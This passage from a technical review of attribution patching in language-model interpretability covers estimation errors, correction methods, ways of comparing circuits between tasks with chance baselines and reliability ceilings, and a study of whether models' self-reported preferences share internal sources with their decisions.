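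| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Factual completion | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Factual completion | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Factual completion | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Factual completion | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Factual completion | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

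The uncorrected error varies a lot between tasks in the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 20% on the indirect object task and 53% on the factual task. Part of the difference may come from how the prompts are corrupted, which is by swapping a name in the indirect object task and by replacing the third token with a random one in the factual task. On Pythia-410M's indirect object task, a single second-order step overshot and more than doubled the error.

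The factual results are also hard to explain with curvature alone. If curvature were the only cause, more steps should bring the error close to zero, but both stepwise methods level off at nearly the same high values. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients did slightly worse with 35 steps (18.5%) than with ten (17.3%). Much of the remaining error must have some other source.

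The correction is also less efficient than it first seems. One joint calculation can give second-order terms for all the components, but each term then includes that component's interactions with all the others, which an isolated patch does not involve. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that these interactions can be far larger than a component's own curvature. In its timings on Gemma-2-9B, five-step corrections for 256 selected neurons took about 169 seconds per layer, while actually patching all 14,336 neurons took between 53 and 125 seconds.

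### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their main evidence comes from patching MLP neurons before the activation function f. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times that of f, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the curvature of f alone produced errors above 750%. They conclude that AtP\* is incomplete because it corrects only for local nonlinearity.

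This comparison leaves out a factor. By the chain rule, the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's input x is

f″(x) × (slope of M at the neuron's output) + f′(x)² × (curvature of M at the neuron's output)

The first term, the local part, depends on a slope that differs from neuron to neuron, so the curvature of f alone could be a poor predictor even if all the later layers were linear.

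Zhang and Wang's error rates suggest that the local part of the error is large for these neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% when neurons were scored before the activation function and 6% when they were scored after it. A real patch has the same effect on either side of the function, so the drop can only come from removing the neuron's own nonlinearity from the estimate. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the function because the metric is closer to linear there.

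The downstream account is more convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched these at their outputs, after the head's own softmax has acted, so the remaining curvature has to come from later in the network. On these outputs in Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. But AtP\*'s softmax fix is for queries and keys, which this test did not cover. Zhang and Wang also used their own reimplementation of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a component's activation region changes, not as dropping one layer at a time. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well AtP\* handles saturated attention.

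The two accounts are compatible because a saturated softmax is a local problem for the head's own keys and a downstream problem for any earlier component that feeds into them. AtP\* corrects the estimates for the keys but still uses a linear approximation for the earlier components.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) uses real patches to estimate the errors without explaining them. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. The method runs 64 real patches on neurons spread evenly across the ranking, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. It then runs another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

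Compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates, this lowered the mean error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, instead of from a representative sample, made the error worse in eight of nine settings.

Averaging over prompts does not remove these errors, because they tend to recur. In the sigmoid example, the estimate is too low by 0.757, and if x changes in the same way on every prompt, the average will be too low by the same amount. A second version of the method therefore learns each head's typical error from 50 earlier prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the averaged scores by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But it increased the error by 52% for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the training patches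 were skewed towards heads with large estimates. A correction that works for one task may therefore make another task's scores less accurate, even in the same model.

### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older method passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the components that contributed to it. According to Li and Subramani, the forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats some terms as constants. The backward pass also halves the gradient through the product in gated MLP blocks, which multiply two signals.

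Freezing a term can correct an estimate's sign, as it does for SiLU, an activation function in many recent models. SiLU multiplies x by the same sigmoid as in the running example. It rises by 1.83 between −4 and 2, but its slope at −4 is slightly negative, so the ordinary estimate is −0.32. If the backward pass treats the sigmoid as a constant, the slope is 0.018 and the estimate is 0.11, which is positive but still much too small.

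The method takes about as much compute as attribution patching, and *RelP* reports closer agreement with real patches. However, freezing makes the score miss any effect that works only by changing a frozen term. RelP and EAP-IG can pick out different circuits for the same task.

### How the methods compare on MIB

The *MIB* benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from each method's highest-scoring edges and tests how well they perform. One score rises with the amount of performance a circuit recovers, while the other penalizes any departure from the full model's performance, in either direction. Although EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that other attribution methods remain competitive.

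Zhang and Wang tested six of the benchmark's combinations of model and task. EAP-IG recovered more performance than plain edge attribution patching in all six, but departed further from the full model in the three that used Gemma-2-2B. Their five-step correction beat both methods on both measures in five of the six. The exception was indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 for recovered performance and the correction scored 2.15.

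A score above 1 means that some of the circuits outperform the full model, which can happen when the selection leaves out edges that work against the right answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. For example, the developers of GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the softmax, aimed for faithful circuits, but Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching for individual components on 12 of 13 tasks. Accuracy on individual components is a more relevant test than circuit faithfulness for comparing two tasks by their scores.

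### A model where the estimates failed

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also from October 2026, compared estimates with the results of real patches in two models that control robots. The researchers changed the written instruction, for example by using a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the text. They patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. The metric was the squared error in the predicted movement.

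The estimates correlated strongly with the real effects in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (r = 0.089), where the ranking was no better. The worst disagreements came from reversed directions, such as "left" instead of "right". In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Removing these cases barely changed the correlation (r = 0.097), so they don't explain the failure by themselves.

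The study suggests that nonlinear interactions build up over the later layers, perhaps with some saturation. Large patches and a curved metric may contribute, but both models were tested with the same metric and kind of patch. A researcher could not have predicted the problem in π0.5 from the good result on GR00T N1.7.

### What to check before trusting the scores

The most direct check is to actually patch a sample of components and compare the results with the estimates. The sample should cover the whole range of scores, because errors at the top of the ranking can differ from those elsewhere. It should also include both tasks, because errors that recur in both can make the tasks look more similar than they are. The comparison should check signs and sizes as well as correlation, because estimates can correlate well with the true effects and still be several times too small.

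Comparing the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs takes only one more backward pass. In the sigmoid example, the two estimates have sizes of 0.106 and 0.630, and a gap that large is a clear warning of error. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that they are accurate. If x moved from −4 to 4, both would be 0.141, although the true change is 0.964. The reliability score at −4 would be 3.9, high enough to reveal the error. For methods that average gradients, a researcher can double the number of steps and see whether the scores change.

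A sample can easily miss a single important component with a low score. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

Scores can also depend on the choice of prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs, so it makes sense to compute them separately on two halves of the data. If the two sets of scores disagree for one task, they can't support a fine comparison between two tasks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, makes it easier to compare circuits from methods with different assumptions, including gradient scores, the ACDC search and a method that learns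 which components to keep. Because EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between either one and ACDC.

If the estimates fail these checks, the simplest solution may be to patch each attention head directly instead. Even Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 heads, few enough to patch them all on a modest set of prompts.

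## Measuring the similarity of two tasks from their attribution scores

Running attribution patching on two tasks in the same model produces two lists of scores, a = (a₁, …, aₙ) for task A and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) for task B, with one score per component. Reducing the two lists to a single number always loses some information, and the same lists can look almost identical under one measure and nearly opposite under another.

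### Five ways to compare two lists

Jaccard overlap starts by turning each list into a circuit. The researcher chooses a size k, takes the k components with the largest absolute scores for each task, and divides the number in both circuits by the number in either:

J = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

The Jaccard overlap J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Hanna and colleagues sometimes use a simpler overlap, the number of shared items divided by k, the number of items in each circuit. If that fraction is s, then J = s / (2 − s), so two circuits that share half their items have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33. Both measures depend only on which items are above the cutoff, not on the size, order or sign of their scores.

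Rank correlation keeps every component but replaces its score with its position in the ranking. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no scores are tied, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between component i's two ranks. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses it to compare "soft circuits", which are full lists of edge scores with no cutoff. There is no k to choose, but the order of the unimportant edges now counts as much as the order of the important ones. Hanna and colleagues consider this a flaw, because most edges are nearly irrelevant to any given task. Suppose two tasks rank the same 20 components at the top, in the same order, and the other 980 in unrelated orders. The top-20 Jaccard overlap is 1, but ρ is only about 0.06.

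Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two tasks' attribution scores runs from −1 to 1. Atkinson and colleagues use it to compare making decisions with reporting preferences, and call it attribution similarity. Multiplying all of one task's scores by a positive constant doesn't change it, so it doesn't measure how strongly each task depends on the components overall. Each component contributes the product of its two scores, so a few large scores can outweigh thousands of small ones.

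The absolute cosine is the cosine similarity between the two tasks' scores after every score is replaced with its absolute value, and it runs from 0 to 1. It measures whether the same components matter for both tasks, regardless of whether they push towards the right answer or away from it.

A task's layer profile is the sum of its scores in each layer, usually after taking absolute values. Two profiles can be compared by their shape or by where they peak. They are easy to plot and show roughly how deep in the network each task's important components lie, but they don't show which components within a layer are important.

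### An example with six components

Suppose the scores are

a = (8, 3, 2, 0.1, 0, 0)

b = (8, −3, 0, 0, 2, 0.1)

and that a positive score means the component helps the model reach the right answer. Both tasks depend heavily on the first component. The second helps with task A and hinders task B, while each of the others matters for only one task.

The top three components are 1, 2 and 3 for task A, and 1, 2 and 5 for task B. The circuits share two of their four distinct components, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.5. The squares of each task's scores sum to 77.01, so the signed cosine is (64 − 9) / 77.01 = 0.71 and the absolute cosine is (64 + 9) / 77.01 = 0.95.

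| Measure | All six components | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of the top three | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rank correlation, signed scores | −0.09 | −0.95 |
| Rank correlation, absolute scores | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Cosine, signed scores | 0.71 | −0.69 |
| Cosine, absolute scores | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The first component accounts for 83% of the sum of squares in each list, so it largely determines both cosines. Leaving it out changes the signed cosine from 0.71 to −0.69. If every task needs this component, as with an early MLP block that processes all text, then −0.69 is more informative. If the component does something specific to these two tasks, leaving it out would discard the main finding. We can't tell from the scores which is true, but recomputing the cosine without its largest contributors shows how much it depends on them.

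The two cosines differ only because of components whose scores have opposite signs on the two tasks. Here, the second component is the only one, and it contributes −9 to one numerator and +9 to the other.

The signs of the scores also matter when choosing a circuit. If we took the three highest signed scores instead of the three largest absolute ones, task B's circuit would be components 1, 5 and 6, and the Jaccard overlap would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Hanna and colleagues select by absolute score to keep components that work against the right answer.

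Suppose components 1 and 2 are in one layer, 3 and 5 in the next, and 4 and 6 in the last. Both tasks have absolute layer totals of 11, 2 and 0.1, so their layer profiles are identical, although four of the six components matter for only one task.

### Circuit size

In the example, the Jaccard overlap is 1 at k = 1 and k = 2. It falls to 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.33 at k = 4, then returns to 1 at k = 6, when both circuits contain the whole model. It therefore makes sense to plot the overlap over a range of sizes, or at least to try several. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses three definitions of a circuit: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness above 0.85.

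The third definition holds performance constant instead of size. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, also uses this definition, adding components in order of absolute score until the circuit reaches 85% faithfulness. A fixed size can be larger than one circuit needs and far too small for another. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG circuits the same number of edges as ACDC circuits. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%.

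Circuits with equal faithfulness can have very different sizes, which limits their Jaccard overlap. If one circuit has 50 components and the other has 200, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Dividing the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit would give 1 in that case.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) notes that overlap is hard to quantify because there is no well-defined rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit, and because the result could differ if a researcher studied other steps of the processing. The choice of denominator also matters. The paper reports that two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, for indirect object identification and for naming the colour of an object, share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. This is a Jaccard overlap,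 since the 32 include the four heads found only in the first circuit and the three found only in the second. But when the paper compares the colour task with Greater-Than, it divides the four shared components by the 18 in the Greater-Than circuit, which gives 22%. If the colour circuit has 28 heads, the Jaccard overlap is 4/42, or about 10%. The difference between the two comparisons is therefore larger when both use Jaccard overlap than it is in the published percentages.

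A one-directional measure can be more useful when one task has a much better-established circuit than the other. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) find the circuit for sums written in digits, which their models solve well. They then measure how much sums written in words "load" on this circuit by adding up the scores its neurons get on those sums. In the six-component example, task B's loading on task A's top three components is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, while task A's loading on task B's top three is 8 + 3 + 0 = 11. Loading depends on the scale of the scores, so comparing it between tasks requires a common scale.

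### Components, neurons, edges and vectors

Overlap tends to fall as the units get smaller. An MLP block counts as shared even if the two tasks use different neurons inside it, and a head counts as shared even if its output goes to different places. If one task uses the edge from head X to head Y and another uses the edge from X to head Z, the circuits share head X but neither edge. In the tests by Hanna and colleagues, every pair of tasks had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15. An overlap of 0.2 could therefore be low for components and high for edges, so figures from studies that use different units are not comparable.

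The same choice arises within a single component, whose score is normally the sum of one product for each entry of its activation. Atkinson and colleagues keep the products separate, giving each component a vector of scores, and concatenate these vectors before taking the cosine. Suppose a head's activation has two entries, which contribute 1.0 and 0.4 on one task, and 0.4 and 1.0 on another. The summed score is 1.4 on both tasks, but the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.69. Keeping the products separate can therefore show that two tasks use different parts of a component's output.

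However, these vectors depend on the coordinates in which we write the activation. If an activation changes by (2, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1), the products are (2, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the change into (√2, √2) and the gradient into (0, √2), so the products become (0, 2), though their sum is still 2. Neurons have natural coordinates, because the activation function acts on each one separately, but the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. For components that write to the residual stream, the cosine between two tasks' vectors partly depends on the choice of axes, so it is worth computing the version with summed scores as well.

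### Merging token positions

Researchers usually add up a component's scores over all the tokens of a prompt, because the positions in two tasks rarely match. The sum can hide large effects, because positive and negative scores cancel. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) gives the example of an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its total is 0, so it ranks below edges with totals of 4 and 2.

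Taking absolute values before adding prevents this cancellation but can exaggerate the importance of edges with small effects at many positions. In a second example from Haklay and colleagues, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, although the first has the largest single effect. They also compared the sum of absolute scores with the absolute value of the sum on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The two methods disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using one method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Rank correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, depending on how many of the top edges they included, compared with about 0.99 between subsets.

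*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This gives every task one comparable position, but it misses work the model does earlier, such as detecting a repeated name at the token where it repeats. A comparison at the last token may also mostly reflect how the model produces its answers.

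Haklay and colleagues instead divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, and add up the scores within each span. This works well for prompts of different lengths within one task. To compare two tasks this way, a researcher would have to decide which spans correspond, and some spans, such as a name in a story and a number in a sum, may not match well.

### Different metrics and output lengths

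Two tasks often need different metrics, for example a logit difference for one and a probability difference for the other. A constant difference in scale changes neither the cosine similarity nor the rankings. A scale that varies from prompt to prompt is more of a problem, because prompts with large metric changes then dominate the average.

De Varda and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the metric to 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. They also measure the model's preference between the two answers it gives, whether or not these are correct, because their models are usually wrong on sums written in words. Using the correct answer instead would identify the components that would produce that answer, not the ones the model uses. If the metric differs by only 0.1 between the clean and corrupted prompts, rescaling multiplies every score by 10, so prompts on which the model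 hardly distinguishes the answers can outweigh the others. Requiring a minimum difference for including a prompt would prevent this.

Output length is harder to correct for. Atkinson and colleagues measure a decision at the single token that names the chosen option, but measure a self-report at all the tokens of its numbers. The longer output requires extra computation, such as tracking which number comes next. Suppose a report's scores consist of the decision's scores plus a set of scores on other components with the same norm. The cosine would be 1/√2, or 0.71, even though the report uses everything the decision does, in the same proportions. A low similarity between a one-token task and a many-token task is therefore weak evidence that they have separate sources.

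### How much similarity to expect by chance

If two random circuits each contain a fraction p of the components, they share about p² of them, and their expected Jaccard overlap is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Two random circuits have an expected overlap (intersection over union) of 0.005 if each contains 1% of the components, 0.05 if each contains 10% and 0.18 if each contains 30%. The top-1% circuits that de Varda and colleagues compare overlap by only 0.07 to 0.15, but that is 14 to 29 times the overlap expected by chance.

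Attribution methods select some kinds of component more than others whatever the task, so real circuits differ from random draws. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. The model has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Suppose two circuits each contain 45 heads and 25 MLP blocks. If we choose the heads at random from all the heads, and the blocks from all the blocks, the circuits will share about 3 heads and 22 blocks, giving a Jaccard overlap of about 0.22. Two unrelated tasks can therefore have four times the overlap expected from choosing all 70 components at random regardless of type.

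The effect can be even larger. MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG in two Gemma 2 models. The smaller model has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits of 23 MLP blocks each must share at least 20, so their Jaccard overlap is at least 0.77.

Hanna and colleagues test whether an overlap is larger than chance with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each number of shared items in two random draws. This treats every component as equally likely to be drawn. In the example with 70 components per circuit, the expected overlap would be 7 components. The 25 that the circuits share would be more than seven standard deviations above this, purely because both circuits contain disproportionately many MLP blocks. A fairer baseline draws random circuits with the same number of heads and blocks in each layer as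 the real ones. Li and Subramani match their random control sets by size and component type when they test the effect of removing a circuit, and the same idea works for overlap.

To get a baseline for the cosine, we can shuffle one task's scores among components of the same type and layer, recompute the similarity, and repeat this many times. The baseline is often not zero. In the six-component example, shuffling all of task B's scores gives an average signed cosine of 0.20, because most of the scores are positive, and an average absolute cosine of 0.37. The absolute cosine between two long lists of normally distributed noise is about 0.64 (2/π), so a value like 0.6 may mean very little.

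### Repeated runs set a ceiling

The measured similarity between two tasks can't be expected to exceed the similarity between one task and itself on new data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change between repeated runs, using EAP-IG on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.561 with bootstrap samples (prompts drawn at random with replacement from one dataset), 0.790 with newly generated datasets, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, although they paraphrased only two of the three tasks.

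Oddly, the bootstrap samples, which share many prompts, produced less similar circuits than new datasets did. Some of these circuits were also tiny, with between 3 and 33 edges in one comparison. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard overlap to 0.75. I wouldn't treat 0.56 or 0.8 as a general ceiling, but the results show that a ceiling can be well below 1 and has to be measured for each comparison. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap samples.

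Since two tasks have different prompts, the most relevant ceiling on their similarity comes from comparing circuits found with separate sets of prompts for the same task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compare all six pairs of circuits. They also raise the ceiling in some cases by changing EAP-IG to multiply the gradient at each step by the distance the activation moves in that step, instead of by a fixed distance.

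The wording of the prompts has to match as well. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits of individual subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no overlap. If task A uses one kind of template and task B the other, a low similarity may come from the templates. Writing each task in several templates would separate the effect of the template from the effect of the task.

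Changing the attribution method can change a circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of equal size overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60, with less overlap in larger models. Smaller changes to the method can also reduce overlap. When Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores or calculated gradients, some circuits for the same task overlapped by less than 0.1. A comparison of two tasks therefore needs to use the same method and settings for both.

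A simple way to use the baseline and the ceiling together is to calculate

(observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Suppose the observed overlap is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.56. With the matched baseline of 0.22, the result is 0.24. With the unmatched baseline of 0.05, it is 0.49, so the tasks look about twice as similar.

It is harder to say how high the correlation must be for two tasks to count as using the same circuit. Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, and grouped those whose rank correlation in Gemma-2-2B exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 put all the subtasks in one group, while 0.6 gave roughly five groups. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79, so a modest change in the threshold could change which subtasks appear to share a circuit.

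### How errors in the scores affect the similarity

Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an independent random error. The reliability of a list is the share of its variance that comes from the true values, and it equals the expected correlation between two independent runs. The errors increase the variance of both lists but add nothing, on average, to their covariance, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of a × reliability of b)

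With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a perfect correlation appears as √0.48, or about 0.69. The same formula holds approximately for the signed cosine if the errors average zero. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. *Application of a correlation correction factor in a microarray cross-platform reproducibility study* corrects for it when comparing measurements of gene activity from different technologies.

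To estimate the reliability of a task's scores, a researcher can split the prompts in half, compute the scores on each half, and correlate the two sets. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full average is 2r / (1 + r), so half-sample correlations of 0.67 and 0.43 for two tasks correspond to reliabilities of about 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing an observed correlation between the tasks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, about 0.69, corrects for the noise. An observed correlation of 0.35 would then suggest a true one of about 0.51. Averaging over more prompts improves reliability by reducing random error. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's estimated effect across prompts was often larger than its mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 10% of the mean.

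Noise can instead raise the absolute cosine. If two tasks have no components in common, their true absolute cosine is 0, but noise gives every component a positive absolute score on both tasks, so the measured cosine is above 0. Noise affects Jaccard overlap mainly through components near the cutoff, so that measure has no equally simple correction.

Errors shared by both tasks raise the measured similarity instead. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* adds a common error to the model above, which adds the variance of that error to the covariance of the two lists. If the true scores are unrelated and have a variance of 1, a common error with variance 0.5 produces a correlation of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. Splitting the prompts won't reveal this error, because it is present in both halves and makes the scores look more reliable.

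A single error shared by both tasks can change the sign of the cosine. Suppose the first component in the six-component example has a true effect of 1 on each task, but attribution patching estimates it as 8 both times. The true signed cosine is (1 − 9) / 14.01 = −0.57, but the measured one is still 0.71. It is therefore best to use real patches to check the components with the largest products |aᵢbᵢ|, since they contribute most to the cosine. In this example, only the first two components have nonzero products, so patching them on both tasks would reveal the error.

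## Attribution similarity between making a decision and reporting on it

A language model that tends to choose quiet hotels may also report that it cares about noise. The report is accurate, but it may have a different source from the choices. Atkinson and colleagues call a self-report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) states the causal requirement that changing the internal property must change the report.

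Atkinson and colleagues reasoned that if both tasks draw on the same stored preferences, the same parts of the model should score highly on both. Models that report accurately should then have a higher attribution similarity between the two tasks.

### Characters with hidden preferences

The setting comes from *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character chose between things of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators, and had a random weight for each of five attributes. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were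 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result.

Atkinson and colleagues moved the setting to Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals they could study. One of their characters is Prometheus, who chooses between hotels that differ in distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. Each weight pᵢ lies between −100 and 100, and the value of a hotel x is

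value(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. If noise ranges from 30 to 70 decibels and has a weight of −100, ten extra decibels lower a hotel's value by 25. The character always prefers the hotel with the higher value.

In the decision task, the model sees two hotels and answers "A" or "B". In the self-report task, it sees two hotels and gives five numbers, one for each attribute, without stating a choice. The two tasks take place in separate conversations, so the model can't infer its attribute weights from its earlier answers.

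The researchers estimate the weights a model uses by fitting a logistic regression to its probabilities of answering "A" or "B" on 16 decisions. They average its reported weights over 24 prompts. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights the model uses and the character's true weights. Self-report accuracy, which the paper calls "faithfulness", is the correlation between the weights the model uses and the weights it reports.

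### An early and a late checkpoint

Atkinson and colleagues trained the models with low-rank adapters, which leave a model's own weights unchanged and add a small correction to the output of each linear layer. They trained one adapter for Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters and compared two checkpoints saved during training. At checkpoint 1000, decision performance was already 0.82, but self-report accuracy was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had reached 0.92 and self-report accuracy 0.83, although the training data contained no self-reports.

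The checkpoints seem to differ mainly in where the adapter stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter's corrections layer by layer, the late checkpoint's behaviour changed 5 to 6 layers earlier in the network than the early checkpoint's. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for existing language mechanisms to read it.

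An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports this. With adapters on all 40 layers, the model learned to choose well but not to report accurately. Restricting the adapters to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement can't come simply from having fewer weights to train.

The early checkpoint's failure is also specific to answering immediately. When the model could write out its reasoning first, its self-reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. It might, for example, have imagined some choices and inferred the weights from them. The early checkpoint therefore seems to have usable information about its preferences that its immediate reports don't reflect.

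### Thirty-two pairs of small adapters

Two checkpoints are too few for a statistical comparison, so Atkinson and colleagues froze both and trained small adapters on top for just 24 steps. Each adapter covered one character that neither checkpoint had seen. They trained the adapters in pairs that differed only in the checkpoint underneath, with the same character, training data, settings and starting weights. Both checkpoints could already do the decision task, so the adapters should mostly have stored the new character's preferences.

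The researchers kept a pair only if:

- self-report accuracy was below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one;
- both adapters gave reports in the right format at least 90% of the time;
- both had a decision performance of at least 0.9.

This left 32 pairs. All the adapters on the late checkpoint were accurate reporters, and all those on the early checkpoint were inaccurate reporters.

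### Scoring an adapter

This experiment compares the model with the small adapter off and on, keeping the prompt the same instead of corrupting it. It scores only the adapter's corrections, so the scores show where the adapter contributes to each task, but not which parts of the frozen model use those corrections.

The calculation uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two states:

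1. Multiply all the adapter's outputs by the same scale β, using seven values from 0.07 to 0.93.
2. At each scale, measure the KL divergence between the predictions of the model with the full adapter and those with the scaled adapter.
3. Multiply each entry of each adapter output by the gradient of this divergence.
4. Average over the seven scales, add up the results over all tokens, and average over 50 prompts.
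5. Join all the scores for a task into one long list, and take the cosine between the lists for the two tasks.

For adapter site s, meaning one linear layer that the adapter modifies, steps 3 and 4 give each prompt the scores

aₛ = Σₜ (1/K) Σₖ δₛ,ₜ(βₖ) ⊙ ∇L(βₖ)

where t runs over the tokens, K is the number of steps, δ is the adapter's output before scaling, L is the KL divergence, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and βₖ = (k − ½)/K. In the decision task, L is measured where the model predicts "A" or "B". In the self-report task, it is averaged over the positions that predict the digits of the five numbers, plus the position after each number, which distinguishes 10 from 100.

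Scaling all the outputs together avoids the double counting that affects ordinary attribution scores. In the earlier toy model, component A added 1 to the metric and component B doubled A's output, so their separate scores summed to 5 although the total change was 3. If A and B are instead adapter outputs at scale β, A adds β, while B takes β as input, doubles it and adds β × 2β. Averaging over all scales gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, which sum to the correct total. With enough steps, we can therefore read the scores in each layer as that layer's share of the adapter's effect.

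### The difference between the groups

The mean attribution similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). When Atkinson and colleagues dropped their three filters and picked 10 pairs at random, the difference was 0.21 (interval 0.09 to 0.33).

The groups overlap considerably, with standard deviations of 0.26 for accurate reporters and 0.10 for inaccurate ones. If both distributions were normal, a random accurate reporter would have a higher similarity than a random inaccurate one about 82% of the time, and about one in six accurate reporters would score below the mean for inaccurate ones.

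The difference may come from the layer where the decision scores peak. In accurate reporters, the layer totals for both tasks peak at layer 38 of 64. In inaccurate reporters, the self-report totals also peak at layer 38, but the decision totals peak at layer 49. This fits the idea that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough.

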